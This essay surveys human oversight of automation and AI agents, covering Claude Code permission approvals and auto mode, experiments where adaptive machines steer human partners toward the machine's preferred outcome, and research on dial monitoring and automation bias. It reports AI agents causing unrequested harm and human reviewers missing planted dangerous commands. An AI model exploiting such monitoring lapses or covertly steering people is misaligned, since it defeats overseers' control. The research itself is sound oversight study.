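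In a field study by Alan and colleagues, people chose how much autonomy to give an AI agent that helped switch their electricity tariff. Half raised the agent to a semi-autonomous level, the rest kept it at the lowest level, and nobody chose full autonomy. People may have been cautious because money was involved, but some may simply have left the setting alone.

The division of work in hand-and-brain chess has a close parallel in programming. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's AI agent for writing and running software. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. An AI model classified the decisions, so the percentages are approximate. Most programmers seem to have worked much like the brain, while the chess players used both roles equally.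 Programmers have more reason to hand over the writing of code, because it is often the slow part of their work, whereas moving a chess piece takes little effort.

### The autonomy dial in current AI agents

Software designers now use "autonomy dial" for a control that sets how much an AI agent may do without asking. Smashing Magazine's *Designing For Agentic AI* (2026) recommends one as a standard design pattern. In Forge UX Patterns' *The Autonomy Dial*, the control has three positions: the agent only makes suggestions, carries out a plan once the user approves it, or acts first and lets the user review the result. tianpan.co's *Trust Ceilings* (2026) credits the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with the similar term "autonomy slider". Despite their names, these controls usually move in steps rather than sliding continuously.

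No published experiment appears to have given people such a dial on a current AI agent and tested how its positions affect their work and sense of control. Several recent studies come close:

- *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) randomly assigned people to one of three levels of autonomy for an agent that spoke for them in a group discussion. Participants could not choose the level.
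- *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares approving every action, letting a model review the actions, and writing standing rules in advance. This tests who decides about each action, using a simulated day of tasks.
- *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) varied an agent's instructions across five levels of autonomy. It measured how well a supply chain performed, not which level people would pick.
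- *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) asked what makes people prefer autonomy or manual oversight, and gave 20 computer science students a general-purpose agent to use. All were undergraduates who already knew AI chatbots well.

### How often people let agents act without approval

Claude Code originally required users' approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

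Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined millions of interactions with its agents. Experienced users increasingly let Claude Code run without manual approval, according to The Greek Courier's copy of the report (2026). Anthropic takes this as a sign of growing trust, but adds that some users may just have changed the default to suit preferences they already had.

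Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gave more detailed figures. Users approved 97% of requests for permission, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with these requests switched off. The high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because most of the requests were probably safe and an attentive person would have approved them too. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they were willing to object when deciding what Claude should do.

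A controlled test gives better evidence that people miss dangerous requests. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check called auto mode, which blocks actions it classifies as risky and allows the rest, stopped 89% of the same commands.

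The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose files were at risk. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it does not report how many safe commands auto mode blocked in this test. That number matters because a check that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones but be useless. Still, a tester who approves a clearly dangerous command provides little protection, and the office robot's constant unanswered questions suggest that the problem is not limited to programming.

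Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may well have kept manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves when these involve high-stakes changes to live systems.

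On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans. Before then, people had to change a setting to switch off permission requests, so doing so was some evidence of what they wanted. Later usage figures will be harder to interpret because, as with the robot-arm settings that stayed at the starting position, people may have kept the default without preferring it.

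## Tuning a control while an AI adapts to it

In the cooking game, the AI partner responds to the player's chosen setting in the same way for the whole round. In *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied a control whose effect keeps changing because an AI adjusts to every movement the person makes. Participants used a computer mouse to try to shrink a circle on a screen, which the researchers compare to turning a radio dial until the static fades.

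The circle's radius showed a number that the participant tried to make as small as possible. The number depended on the positions of the participant's cursor and the AI, which the participant could not see. The AI adjusted its own position to reduce a different number, which depended on the same two positions. The task was more like tuning a radio to a station that changes its frequency whenever the listener turns the dial.

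### The game and its displays

Isa and colleagues recruited people in the United States and Britain through the website Prolific. Thirty people played each of four versions. In the one-dimensional version, only left and right movements of the cursor counted, and the AI adjusted two numbers. In the other three, up and down movements counted too, and the AI adjusted one or two numbers. Each trial lasted 25 seconds, and the researchers analysed the last five seconds. The program reversed the directions in some trials so that people could not memorise the best spot.

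Three versions used the circle, which showed only the current cost. The fourth replaced it with a grid of 49 shaded dots around the cursor, where lighter dots marked positions with a lower cost. People using the grid could see which way to move without testing different directions.

### Nash and Stackelberg equilibria

When two players have different costs and each controls only one of the positions, there is no single best outcome for the pair. Game theory offers several predictions about where they will end up, and a smaller game shows how two of them differ. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, had used it in earlier experiments at the same university. The person's control has a position h between −1 and 1, the machine has a position m, and their costs are:

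person's cost = ½h² + (7/30)m² − ⅓hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125

machine's cost = ½m² + h² − hm

The person's cost is lowest when h = 0.1 and m = 0.7, and the machine's is lowest when h and m are both 0. The cost at each of these points is 0. Neither side can choose the point where its own cost is lowest, because each controls only one of the two positions, h for the person and m for the machine.

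A player's best response is the position that gives the lowest cost when the other player stays put. For any fixed m, the person's cost is a U-shaped curve with its lowest point at h = m/3 − 2/15. The machine's best response is to copy the person's position, m = h.

At a Nash equilibrium, each player's position is the best response to the other's, so neither gains by moving alone. Substituting m = h into the person's best response gives h = h/3 − 2/15, so h and m are both −0.2. The person's cost there is 0.144, and it would rise to 0.164 if the person moved to 0 while the machine stayed at −0.2.

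But suppose the machine follows whenever the person moves. Moving to 0 then brings the machine to 0 as well, and the person's cost falls to 0.096. A person who allows for this can replace m with h throughout the cost, which leaves:

0.4h² − 0.16h + 0.096

This cost is lowest, at 0.080, when h = 0.2. The result is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player (the leader) moves first and takes the other's best response into account. It isn't a Nash equilibrium, because if the machine stayed at 0.2, the person could do better by moving back to about −0.07. The machine's cost is 0.020 at both the Nash and Stackelberg equilibria, so only the person gains from the change.

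### How the AI's speed changed the result

In the 2024 game, Isa and colleagues chose the costs so that the Nash equilibrium put the person's cursor at −0.25 in each direction and the Stackelberg equilibrium, with the person as leader, put it at +0.25. They then varied only how fast the AI adapted. At each step, the AI moved a set fraction of the way from its current position to its best response. The fractions were 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. (The paper calls this adaptation rate α, but it has nothing to do with the assistance level.)

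At a rate of 0, the AI stayed at its Nash position for the whole trial, and at 1 it jumped straight to its best response. With the circle display, the program recorded 60 steps a second, so an AI with a rate of 0.001 would cover about 6% of the distance to its best response in a second, one with a rate of 0.01 about 45%, and one with a rate of 0.1 nearly all of it.

With the circle, people's median position was near the Nash equilibrium at 0.001, near the middle at 0.01 and near the Stackelberg equilibrium at 0.1. Their costs fell as the AI got faster. A likely reason is that people judge a movement by what happens to the circle in the next moment. A slow AI has barely moved by then, so they see the effect of their own movement alone, but a fast AI has already responded, so they see the combined effect of both movements and act like a Stackelberg leader.

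Isa and colleagues suggest that people can better anticipate a fast AI, but their simulation gets the same result without anticipation. The simulated person tries a small movement in each of two opposite directions, lets the AI take ten steps after each, and then moves in whichever direction gave the better result. A person can therefore lead in this game without knowing that anything is following them.

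The AI's own cost was lowest at the middle rate, where it came close to zero. This happened because the researchers had placed the AI's lowest-cost point halfway between the two equilibria, so people passed it on the way from one to the other. The result doesn't show that a moderate rate is good for AIs in general.

### A display that leaves out the AI's reaction

With the grid of dots, people had more information but ended up closer to the Nash equilibrium, and their costs rose at the middle rate. The program calculated each dot's cost as if the AI would stay where it was, so the grid pointed people towards their best response to the AI's current position, even when the AI was about to move. Isa and colleagues suggest that people relied on the grid when the AI was slow and on the colour at the cursor when the AI was fast.

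The comparison may be flawed because the program recorded 60 steps a second with the circle but only 24 with the grid. If the AI moved once per recorded step, as the published procedure implies, it was also slower in real time with the grid. At a rate of 0.01, it would have covered about 21% of the distance in a second with the grid, compared with 45% with the circle. A slower AI by itself pushes people towards the Nash equilibrium, so the grid may explain only part of the difference between the displays. The paper compares medians and does not test whether that difference is statistically significant.

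### Changing the machine's rule

The adaptation rate is only one part of a machine's rule. Chasnov and colleagues kept the two costs above and tested three ways for the machine to learn, each with a new group of 20 people from Prolific. Participants moved a mouse or a finger from side to side to make a black bar as short as possible. The screen was the same in all three experiments and never showed the machine's position.

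The table shows where a person who always finds the lowest available cost should end up under different rules, and what each side's cost would be.

| Machine's rule | Person's position | Machine's position | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at −0.2 | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Copy the person (m = h) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Move 1.35 times as far as the person | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
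| Move 5/11 as far as the person | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

The first experiment tested seven adaptation rates, and the first two rows of the table show the slowest and the fastest. People's positions did not differ significantly from the Nash equilibrium at the slowest rate or from the Stackelberg equilibrium at the fastest. But the slowest rate is a weak test of Nash equilibrium as a prediction about two players, because the researchers fixed the machine at its Nash position and the person only had to find the best response.

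In the second experiment, the machine began by copying the person. It then played trials in pairs, shifting its position slightly in one trial of each pair to estimate how people reacted. It adopted the rule that would give it the best result if people kept reacting that way. But people adapted to each new rule, so the machine had to estimate their reactions again. In theory, repeating this leads to the outcome in the third row of the table, where each side correctly predicts how the other will react.

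Judging by the published effect sizes, people had moved about two-thirds of the way from the Stackelberg equilibrium to this new point after ten rounds. The change lowered the person's cost and raised the machine's. Although each new rule was the best one for the reactions the machine had just measured, the machine's cost ended up higher than if it had kept copying.

### Steering people to the machine's favourite point

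The third experiment used a simpler method and had the opposite result. The machine again played trials in pairs, but it varied how far it moved in response to the person. It then compared its cost in the two trials and adjusted its response rule in the direction that lowered its cost.

To reach its optimum, where both it and the person are at 0, the machine had to make 0 the person's best position too. Staying at 0 would not have worked, because the person would then have moved to about −0.13. If the person moves slightly right from 0, their cost rises directly, but the machine also moves right, which lowers their cost. These effects cancel if the machine moves 5/11 as far as the person. Moving left is no better, so the person has no reason to leave 0. Game theorists call this a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader commits to a rule for responding instead of a position.

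The machine could find this rule without information about the person's cost. Judging again by the effect sizes, people moved about four-fifths of the way from 0.2 to 0 over ten rounds. The machine's cost fell over those rounds, while theirs rose. Practice cannot easily explain this, since it should have helped people lower their costs.

Chasnov and colleagues report that the final positions did not differ significantly from the machine's target (p = 0.07 for the person and 0.06 for the machine), which is weak evidence that people reached it. The published statistics also fit a sample of ten better than the stated 20, since a t-value of 2.1 gives p = 0.07 with ten people but about 0.05 with 20. There is much stronger evidence that the machine moved people a long way towards its target. They also report that people's positions shifted towards the machine's target in a follow-up that tried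 nine different ones.

The machine's rule therefore moved the result in either direction while the person's cost function and instructions stayed the same. Whether the person ends up better or worse off depends on the starting point. At the point best for the machine, the person's cost is 0.096, which is worse than the 0.080 when the machine copied them but much better than the 0.144 at the Nash equilibrium. Someone who had previously played against a motionless machine might have thought this one was helpful.

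### A machine that searches for the person's optimum

A machine can also use people's reactions to find what they want. In the game in *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (Isa, Ratliff and Burden, 2025), the person and the machine share a cost function, but only the person can see it. The cost is ½h² + ½m², where h and m are the person's and the machine's positions, so it is lowest when both are 0. The machine has to learn this from the person's movements.

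Suppose the machine's estimates of the best positions are 0 for the person and 0.6 for itself. In one trial it stays at 0.6. In the other it moves as far as the person does, so a person who moves left pulls the machine left as well. The person's cost is now lowest at −0.3, which brings the machine to 0.3. In effect, the person accepts a worse position for themselves to move the machine towards a better one, and the machine takes 0.3 as its new estimate for itself. In the next round the person can pull it to 0.15.

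Eighty people played the one-dimensional game and 60 played versions with more dimensions. The machine's estimates consistently approached the right answer within ten rounds. This cost is an easy case, because the person's best position does not depend on the machine's position. The researchers also removed anyone who repeatedly failed to find the lowest cost in practice trials, so the machine learned only from people who could do the task.

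### Moving a control and determining the outcome

These experiments make it hard to infer a person's preference from a control's position. In the game by Chasnov and colleagues, a person with the same cost function would settle at −0.2, 0, 0.2 or 0.28 depending on the machine's rule. They could move freely, and at each of these points they were doing the best they could. A researcher who had only a record of the cursor might conclude that these were four people with different preferences.

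Counting how often someone moves the control would not solve this either, because people can search energetically for the lowest cost while the machine's rule determines where they will find it. A better test of influence would be to change what the person wants and see whether the joint result changes to match. It should do so with the machine that searches for the person's optimum. With the machine that learned to reach 0, a modest change in the person's cost should lead only to a new rule that brings both sides back to 0. The nine favourite points show that the result follows the machine's goal, but the test also needs an experiment that keeps the machine's goal fixed and varies the person's.

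People who realised that the machine was learning from them might behave differently, for example by accepting a higher cost for a few rounds to teach it a different rule. Chasnov and colleagues point out that a machine could respond with still more elaborate reasoning, and so on without end, but they saw no sign of this. Trials lasted 20 to 40 seconds and the payment was fixed at two dollars, so people had little opportunity or reason to try. The closing questionnaire covered effort and frustration but not the sense of agency, so we don't know whether people felt in control while the machine was steering them.

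The costs were also artificial, since the experimenters chose them, displayed them continuously and told people to minimise them. As Gopinath and colleagues argued, nobody can write down the right cost for a real assistive robot. *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* describes a system that instead estimates a person's priorities from how they perform a tracking task. With ten participants, its estimate of how much they cared about position levelled off after about 15 seconds of active effort and dropped quickly when they were told to be passive. That is fast enough to be useful, but preferences about independence may be much harder to infer from a few seconds of movement.

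The machines were very simple too. Each followed a rule with one or a few adjustable numbers, so the equilibria could be calculated in advance. Current AI systems can respond to a person in far more ways, and these experiments cannot show whether people would settle into a predictable equilibrium with them.

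## Watching dials after control has been handed over

People in the tuning games moved a control throughout every trial. An operator who has switched a plant's pumps to automatic instead watches the instruments and steps in if the automation fails. Researchers first studied this job in the laboratory with banks of dials, and later added automated aids that monitored the instruments alongside the person.

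In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", Lisanne Bainbridge argued that people are badly suited to monitoring automated systems. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, describes her argument and related research. People are poor at watching for rare events, and in one classic study even highly motivated participants struggled to stay attentive for more than about half an hour. When something does go wrong, the person monitoring has to take over without having followed what led up to it, using skills that have faded from lack of practice. The article gives the example of China Airlines Flight 006 in 1985, when reliance on the Boeing 747's autopilot during an engine failure contributed to the pilot's disorientation and the aircraft fell 30,000 feet.

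Bainbridge wrote about whole jobs in aircraft and industrial plants, and a laboratory can test only parts of her argument. The dial experiments test whether people look at the right instrument at the right time.

### How often a dial needs a look

John Senders began this line of research in the 1950s. His participants watched four or six round dials whose pointers moved unpredictably, and pressed a hand switch whenever a pointer crossed a limit. The switch had no effect on the pointers. Some pointers moved much faster than others, so a person who looked at every dial equally often would look at the slow ones more than necessary and miss crossings on the fast ones.

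Senders described each pointer by its bandwidth, the highest frequency in its movement, measured in hertz (cycles per second). A pointer's quickest swing back and forth takes about two seconds at 0.48 hertz and about 33 seconds at 0.03 hertz.

If a pointer swings steadily back and forth once every two seconds, someone who looks at it once every two seconds always catches it at the same point, so it seems to stand still. They must look at least twice per swing to detect the movement. The Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem, a result from communications engineering, extends this to irregular movements. Regular looks can capture the whole movement if there are at least two for every cycle of its highest frequency, so an observer needs to look 2W times a second at a pointer with bandwidth W.

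Senders's six dials had bandwidths of 0.03, 0.05, 0.12, 0.20, 0.32 and 0.48 hertz. Looking at each dial at twice its bandwidth takes 2.4 looks a second in total. The fastest dial needs a look about once a second and the slowest about once every 17 seconds.

Whether anyone can keep this up depends on how long each look takes. Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, proposed a formula:

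time per look = K × log₂(A / E) + C

A is the typical size of the pointer's swings, and E is the reading error the person can accept. K is the time it takes to absorb one bit of information, and C is the fixed time needed to move the eyes and take the shortest possible look. Reading a dial twice as precisely takes K more seconds per look. Multiplying the time per look by the number of looks per second gives the share of the person's time that a dial takes up. If every look took 0.4 seconds, the six dials would take up 96% of the person's time. At 0.45 seconds they would take up 108%, which is more time than the person has.

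A monitor can miss events well before reaching 100%, because two dials may need attention at the same moment. Senders and colleagues assumed that people can attend to only one source at a time. The second dial therefore has to wait, and its pointer may cross the limit and return before the monitor looks at it. They suggested using queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to calculate how often this would happen.

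### What Senders's participants did

The four-dial experiment supported the rule. Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter recount in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (2018) that five undergraduates watched the dials for an hour a day over 30 days while a camera filmed their eyes. The dials' bandwidths were 0.08, 0.16, 0.32 and 0.64 hertz, which also add up to 1.2. The students looked at each dial about 0.05 + 2.44W times a second, where W is the dial's bandwidth. Their total of about 3.1 looks a second was rather more than the rule requires, but they divided their looks among the dials in roughly the right proportions.

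Five high school students, each with at least ten hours of training, took part in four similar experiments with six dials. How often they looked at each dial followed a straight line almost perfectly, but the line was much flatter, at 0.18 + 0.61W. The table compares this line with the rule.

| Bandwidth (hertz) | Looks a second under the 2W rule | Looks a second on Senders's fitted line |
|---|---|---|
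| 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| All six dials | 2.40 | 1.81 |

The students looked at the slowest dial about three times as often as necessary and at the fastest only half as often as necessary. Senders thought the students might forget what a slow dial had shown and look again. They might also have read the pointer's speed as well as its position. A look that gives both counts as two, so the required rate drops from 2W to W. On that basis, the students looked often enough at every dial except the fastest, where they fell just short. But Eisma and colleagues point out that this cannot explain why people with four dials behaved so differently.

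The sampling theorem is also an odd standard for this task, because it concerns reconstructing a pointer's whole path from a complete set of looks, including later ones. A monitor doesn't need the path, but has to react when the pointer crosses a limit. Senders and colleagues recognised that their participants were only checking whether each pointer was within its limits. They explained that the number of looks rose in proportion to bandwidth because all the pointers swung equally widely and had equally distant limits. Under those conditions, a pointer that moves twice as fast crosses its limit about twice as often. A fast pointer that never came near its limit would need hardly any looks.

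The straight line therefore does not establish that people follow the theorem. In *On Senders's models of visual sampling behavior*, Eisma, Hancock and de Winter count such linear relations among the key findings of Senders's work. These relations are useful for predicting where people will look, but they do not show how people decide where to look.

### Looking when the pointer moves

Senders's simplest model assumes that people learn how fast each dial tends to move and look more often at the faster ones. He also proposed conditional models, in which the next look depends on what the person saw last time. *Effect of gaze-contingent windows on visual sampling* (Bakay, 2022) describes one in which people remember each pointer's angle and estimate when it will reach the limit. Senders could not test these models against his data because he had not recorded the pointers' positions together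 with the eye movements.

In a 2018 experiment by Eisma and colleagues at Delft University of Technology, 86 students watched seven 90-second videos of six round dials on a computer screen. The pointers moved with the same bandwidths that Senders had used, and the students pressed the space bar whenever a pointer crossed a dashed line. An eye tracker recorded their gaze 2,000 times a second, while Senders had used film at 12 frames a second.

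The students had practised for only 20 seconds, with a single dial, yet they distributed their looks almost exactly as Senders's trained participants had, at roughly 0.20 + 0.64W. Senders had insisted that his theory applied to skilled monitors, writing, "No novices need apply." The students' slope rose only from 0.61 in the first video to 0.68 in the last, so they had little to learn or learned it very quickly.

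The pointer records suggest that students chose which dial to look at by the position and speed of its pointer. They were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was at the line as when it was 45 degrees away. They also looked at a dial more while its pointer was moving quickly. When the pointer of a slow dial briefly sped up, they looked at that dial about as much as they looked at the fast dials.

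The position of the dials mattered too. When the two fastest dials were in the middle of the screen, the slope was 1.00 and students caught 53% of crossings. When the fast dials were in the corners, the layout that demanded the most eye movement, the slope was 0.44 and students caught 48%. Students seem to have avoided long eye movements even when a distant dial needed watching.

But people can respond to a pointer's speed before looking at it only if they notice the movement from the corner of the eye. Senders had tried to prevent this with thin pointers and widely spaced dials, but his earlier research gave him reason to doubt that he had succeeded. In 1955, he and two colleagues had found that people could almost perfectly distinguish dial settings 45 degrees apart, even when the dial was 40 degrees from where they were looking.

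### Hiding the other dials

Eisma, Bakay and de Winter (2023), in *Expectancy or Salience?*, tested this by blocking people's peripheral vision. Thirty-three students watched 60-second versions of the seven videos twice. They saw all six dials in one set, and in the other they saw only a circle around the point where they were looking. The circle was slightly larger than one dial, and everything outside it was plain grey.

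| Measure | All dials visible | One dial visible at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Extra looks a second for each extra hertz of bandwidth | 0.47 | 0.095 |
| Extra share of viewing time for each extra hertz | 33.6 percentage points | 13.9 percentage points |
| Crossings caught | 46.8% | 31.1% |
| Presses a second | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Presses a second that matched no crossing | 0.12 | 0.06 |

With one dial visible at a time, students looked almost as often at the slow dials as at the fast ones. The best student's slope was 0.34, below the average with all the dials visible. Students no longer looked more at a dial when its pointer was moving fast, and they stayed longer on each dial before moving on. Evidently, much of the effect that Senders had credited to learning came from seeing movement in the corner of the eye.

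Expectation still played some part. During each minute-long video, students shifted more of their viewing time towards the fast dials, even when they could see only one dial at a time. In that condition, the slope of viewing time against dial speed rose from 10.0 percentage points per hertz in the first 15 seconds to 16.3 in the last 15. The students also caught slightly more crossings with practice, 29% in their first video and 34% in their last.

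Eisma and colleagues conclude that attention is guided by both expectation and salience (how much something stands out). *Supplementary data for the article* (2023), the record of the experiment's data, goes further and calls salience, rather than expectation, the prime driver. The experiment can't support that ranking, because students had little chance to build up expectations. The dials were in different places in every video, so whatever students had learned about the top left dial was useless a minute later. By contrast, some of Senders's participants watched for up to 30 hours. People who monitor the same panel for years could rely much more on what they have learned.

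Hiding the dials removed their outlines as well as their movement, so students could no longer see where the other dials were and had to aim their eyes at an empty part of the screen. A cleaner test would hide only the pointers and leave the outlines visible.

The detection rates also need some caution, because students used one space bar for all six dials. A press counted as a hit if it came within half a second of any crossing, and crossings came about once a second. If crossings came at random moments, a press made without looking would land near one almost two-thirds of the time. About 80% of presses matched a crossing when all the dials were visible, and about 84% when only one was. Students with a full view caught more crossings largely because they pressed more often. They may have done so because they could see more, because they were more willing to guess, or both. The eye movements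 are stronger evidence than the presses that peripheral vision mattered.

These findings suggest that people will notice an automated system's failure more readily if it causes visible movement than if a reading drifts slowly towards its limit. In the 2018 experiment, students caught only 31% of crossings on the slowest dial, compared with at least 47% on each of the others.

### An aid that is usually right

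Automation can solve this problem by watching the instruments itself and alerting the person. But the person may then stop watching. When people monitor a system too little because it usually works, researchers call it complacency. Automation bias is a broader tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own checking. It can lead people to miss a problem because the aid did not flag it, or to follow the aid's advice when other information contradicts it.

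*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had such an aid with people who did not. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. The gauges were straight scales, like slide rules, instead of round dials.

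Students pressed one button when a gauge entered its red zone, another when three gauges did so at once, and others when their aircraft passed marked points on the map. If nobody responded to a gauge, it returned to normal after ten seconds. For half the students, an automated aid announced these events and said what to do, but the students still had to act themselves. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that the researchers described the aid as highly reliable but not infallible. They told all the students that the gauges were always right.

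The experiment included 100 events. The aid failed to mention six of them and gave wrong instructions on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unmentioned events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though the gauges or map contradicted them. Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six.

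The NASA report also gives overall scores, which complicate the result. The table shows the average number of events handled correctly. The figure of 6.0 is the total for students without the aid minus their other scores.

| Type of event | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| 6 events the aid did not mention | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| 6 events with wrong instructions | 6.0 | 2.1 |
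| All 100 events | 83.7 | 88.7 |

According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, people without the aid outperformed those with it, but in the NASA report this is true only of the 12 events on which the aid failed. Over the whole session, students with the aid did better, giving about 11.2 more correct responses when it worked and about 6.2 fewer when it failed. The aid is therefore worth having unless a mistake on one of those 12 events does more than about 1.8 times as much damage as a mistake on any other event.

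The researchers scored the two kinds of event differently, so the results are not perfectly comparable. On the six unmentioned events, pressing any button, even the wrong one, counted as noticing. That may be why students without the aid appear almost perfect on these events but handled only 82% of the other 88. The difference between students with and without the aid is still large, and both groups were scored the same way.

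Trust ratings would not have predicted these mistakes well. The aid was right 94% of the time, both in mentioning events and in giving instructions, but the students who used it estimated its accuracy at only about 81% and 82% respectively. They relied on the aid more than their own estimates justified.

Students who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and the map missed more events it didn't mention (r = 0.44) and followed more of its wrong instructions (r = 0.66). That feeling may have led to the mistakes, but the students answered these questions at the end, so some may have been explaining their mistakes to themselves.

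### Adding a second person, or a warning

In Skitka's second study in the NASA report, adding a second person made no significant difference to how many events crews missed or how many wrong instructions they followed. The study had 144 students complete four flights with the aid, 48 of them alone and the rest in 48 pairs. On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six events the aid did not mention and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions.

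The second student also had a sheet of 75 multiplication problems to work through, which Skitka included to stand in for a co-pilot's other duties. Real co-pilots do have plenty to do, but someone whose only job was to check the aid might have caught more, so this result doesn't establish that a co-pilot is useless.

Reminders did not help much either. Showing half the crews the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid had no significant effect, and neither did telling students in advance that they must check each instruction. Teaching them about the two kinds of mistake and how to avoid them did help. Crews with this training followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for crews with ordinary training, but they missed just as many of the events that the aid did not report.

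The difference makes sense because people checking an instruction know when to look and at which gauge, but to find an event the aid missed, they have to watch every gauge all the time. Training can persuade people to do this without making them able to keep it up.

### Constant and changing reliability

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, studied what happens when automation's reliability changes. Participants did a joystick task and managed a simulated aircraft's fuel while automation monitored four engine gauges. They also had to catch any engine fault that the automation missed. The gauges were upright scales with moving pointers, so this was not a round-dial experiment either.

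Half of the 24 people in the first experiment used automation whose reliability stayed constant. Some of them had a version that caught 87.5% of faults, and others had one that caught about 56%. For the other half, the automation alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. People with constant reliability caught about 33% of the faults that the automation missed, while people with changing reliability caught about 82%. Average reliability was the same for both halves, so the difference seems to come from the changes, which give people a reason to keep checking the automation.

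The effect also depended on people having to steer and manage fuel while they watched the gauges. In a second experiment, 16 people had only the gauges to watch, and they caught nearly all the faults the automation missed, whether or not its reliability changed. This limits how far Bainbridge's point about vigilance explains the result, because people could watch the gauges well enough for a whole session when they had no other work.

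### When looking less is sensible

Calling these people complacent implies that they should have looked more often. That may be unfair, because checking a reliable system takes time from other tasks. Senders and colleagues had already suggested that an observer weighs the drawbacks of looking against the consequences of missing an event, and looks only when an event has become likely enough. A good aid makes events less likely, so a sensible person will look less often.

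In Skitka's first study, checking the gauges was much less productive with the aid. The eight flights lasted about 67 minutes in total and included 78 gauge events. A gauge stayed in the red for ten seconds, so a student had to look at least every ten seconds, or about 400 times, to be sure of catching every event. That is about five looks per event without the aid. The aid failed to report only four of the gauge events, but a student would still need about 400 looks to be sure of catching those four, or 100 looks for each. Each look also took the student's eyes off the joystick task.

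Someone who decided that checking the dials was a poor use of time would miss most of the events the aid didn't report, so missed events alone don't prove complacency. Researchers would also have to measure how often people checked, and show that they checked less than they should have, given the aid's reliability and the seriousness of a mistake.

Following the wrong instructions is harder to excuse. Each instruction told the student what to check, so checking took one glance, and the gauges were always right. Students believed that nearly one instruction in five was wrong, which would have made a glance well worth taking, yet they followed about two-thirds of the wrong ones. Some may have looked at the gauge without taking in what it showed, which is a different failure from not checking. Others may have reasoned that little depended on the answer, since they were taking part for course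 credit.

How often it is sensible to look at a gauge also depends on who is harmed by a missed event. A student who misses a red gauge loses nothing, so looking less may suit the student. A passenger would want the pilot to look more often, because a missed event could bring down the aircraft and catching one is worth 100 looks.

Eye tracking could help settle the argument. Nobody recorded where the students in Skitka's experiment were looking, so we can't tell which events they never saw and which they saw and ignored. A study could combine the two designs by giving people a bank of dials and an imperfect aid, paying them a known amount for each event they catch, and tracking their eyes. The researchers could then calculate how often a person ought to look at each dial and compare that with how often people actually look.

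### From gauges to AI systems

An article in Communications of the ACM applies Bainbridge's argument to people overseeing AI. If AI systems write the code or the report, more jobs will consist of checking their output. The article warns that people may fail to notice when they need to intervene, and that the work may become more stressful and less satisfying. It suggests that in some cases the AI should monitor the person instead, as a spelling checker does.

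Anthropic's 2026 test, in which most testers approved a planted dangerous command, is similar in design to Skitka's use of wrong instructions. Refusals declined over a session, as one would expect if people check less after a long run of safe requests. But the testers had no equivalent of a gauge that was always right. They had to judge the danger from the command itself, so some may have checked carefully and still missed it.

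That difference makes AI systems harder to monitor than a bank of dials. An engineer can use a dial's marked limit and the measured speed of its pointer to work out how often someone needs to look, but a programmer supervising an AI agent has no such figure. The agent may make fifty harmless changes to a program and then one that deletes a customer's records, and that change may look much like the others on the screen. People in the Delft experiments relied heavily on visible movement to decide where to look. An AI agent's mistake often gives no such signal, so the designer has to supply one. The article recommends that AI systems show a confidence level for each output, which could direct people to the doubtful ones. This would help only if the confidence levels were accurate, because a mistake marked with high confidence would look as safe as a correct answer.
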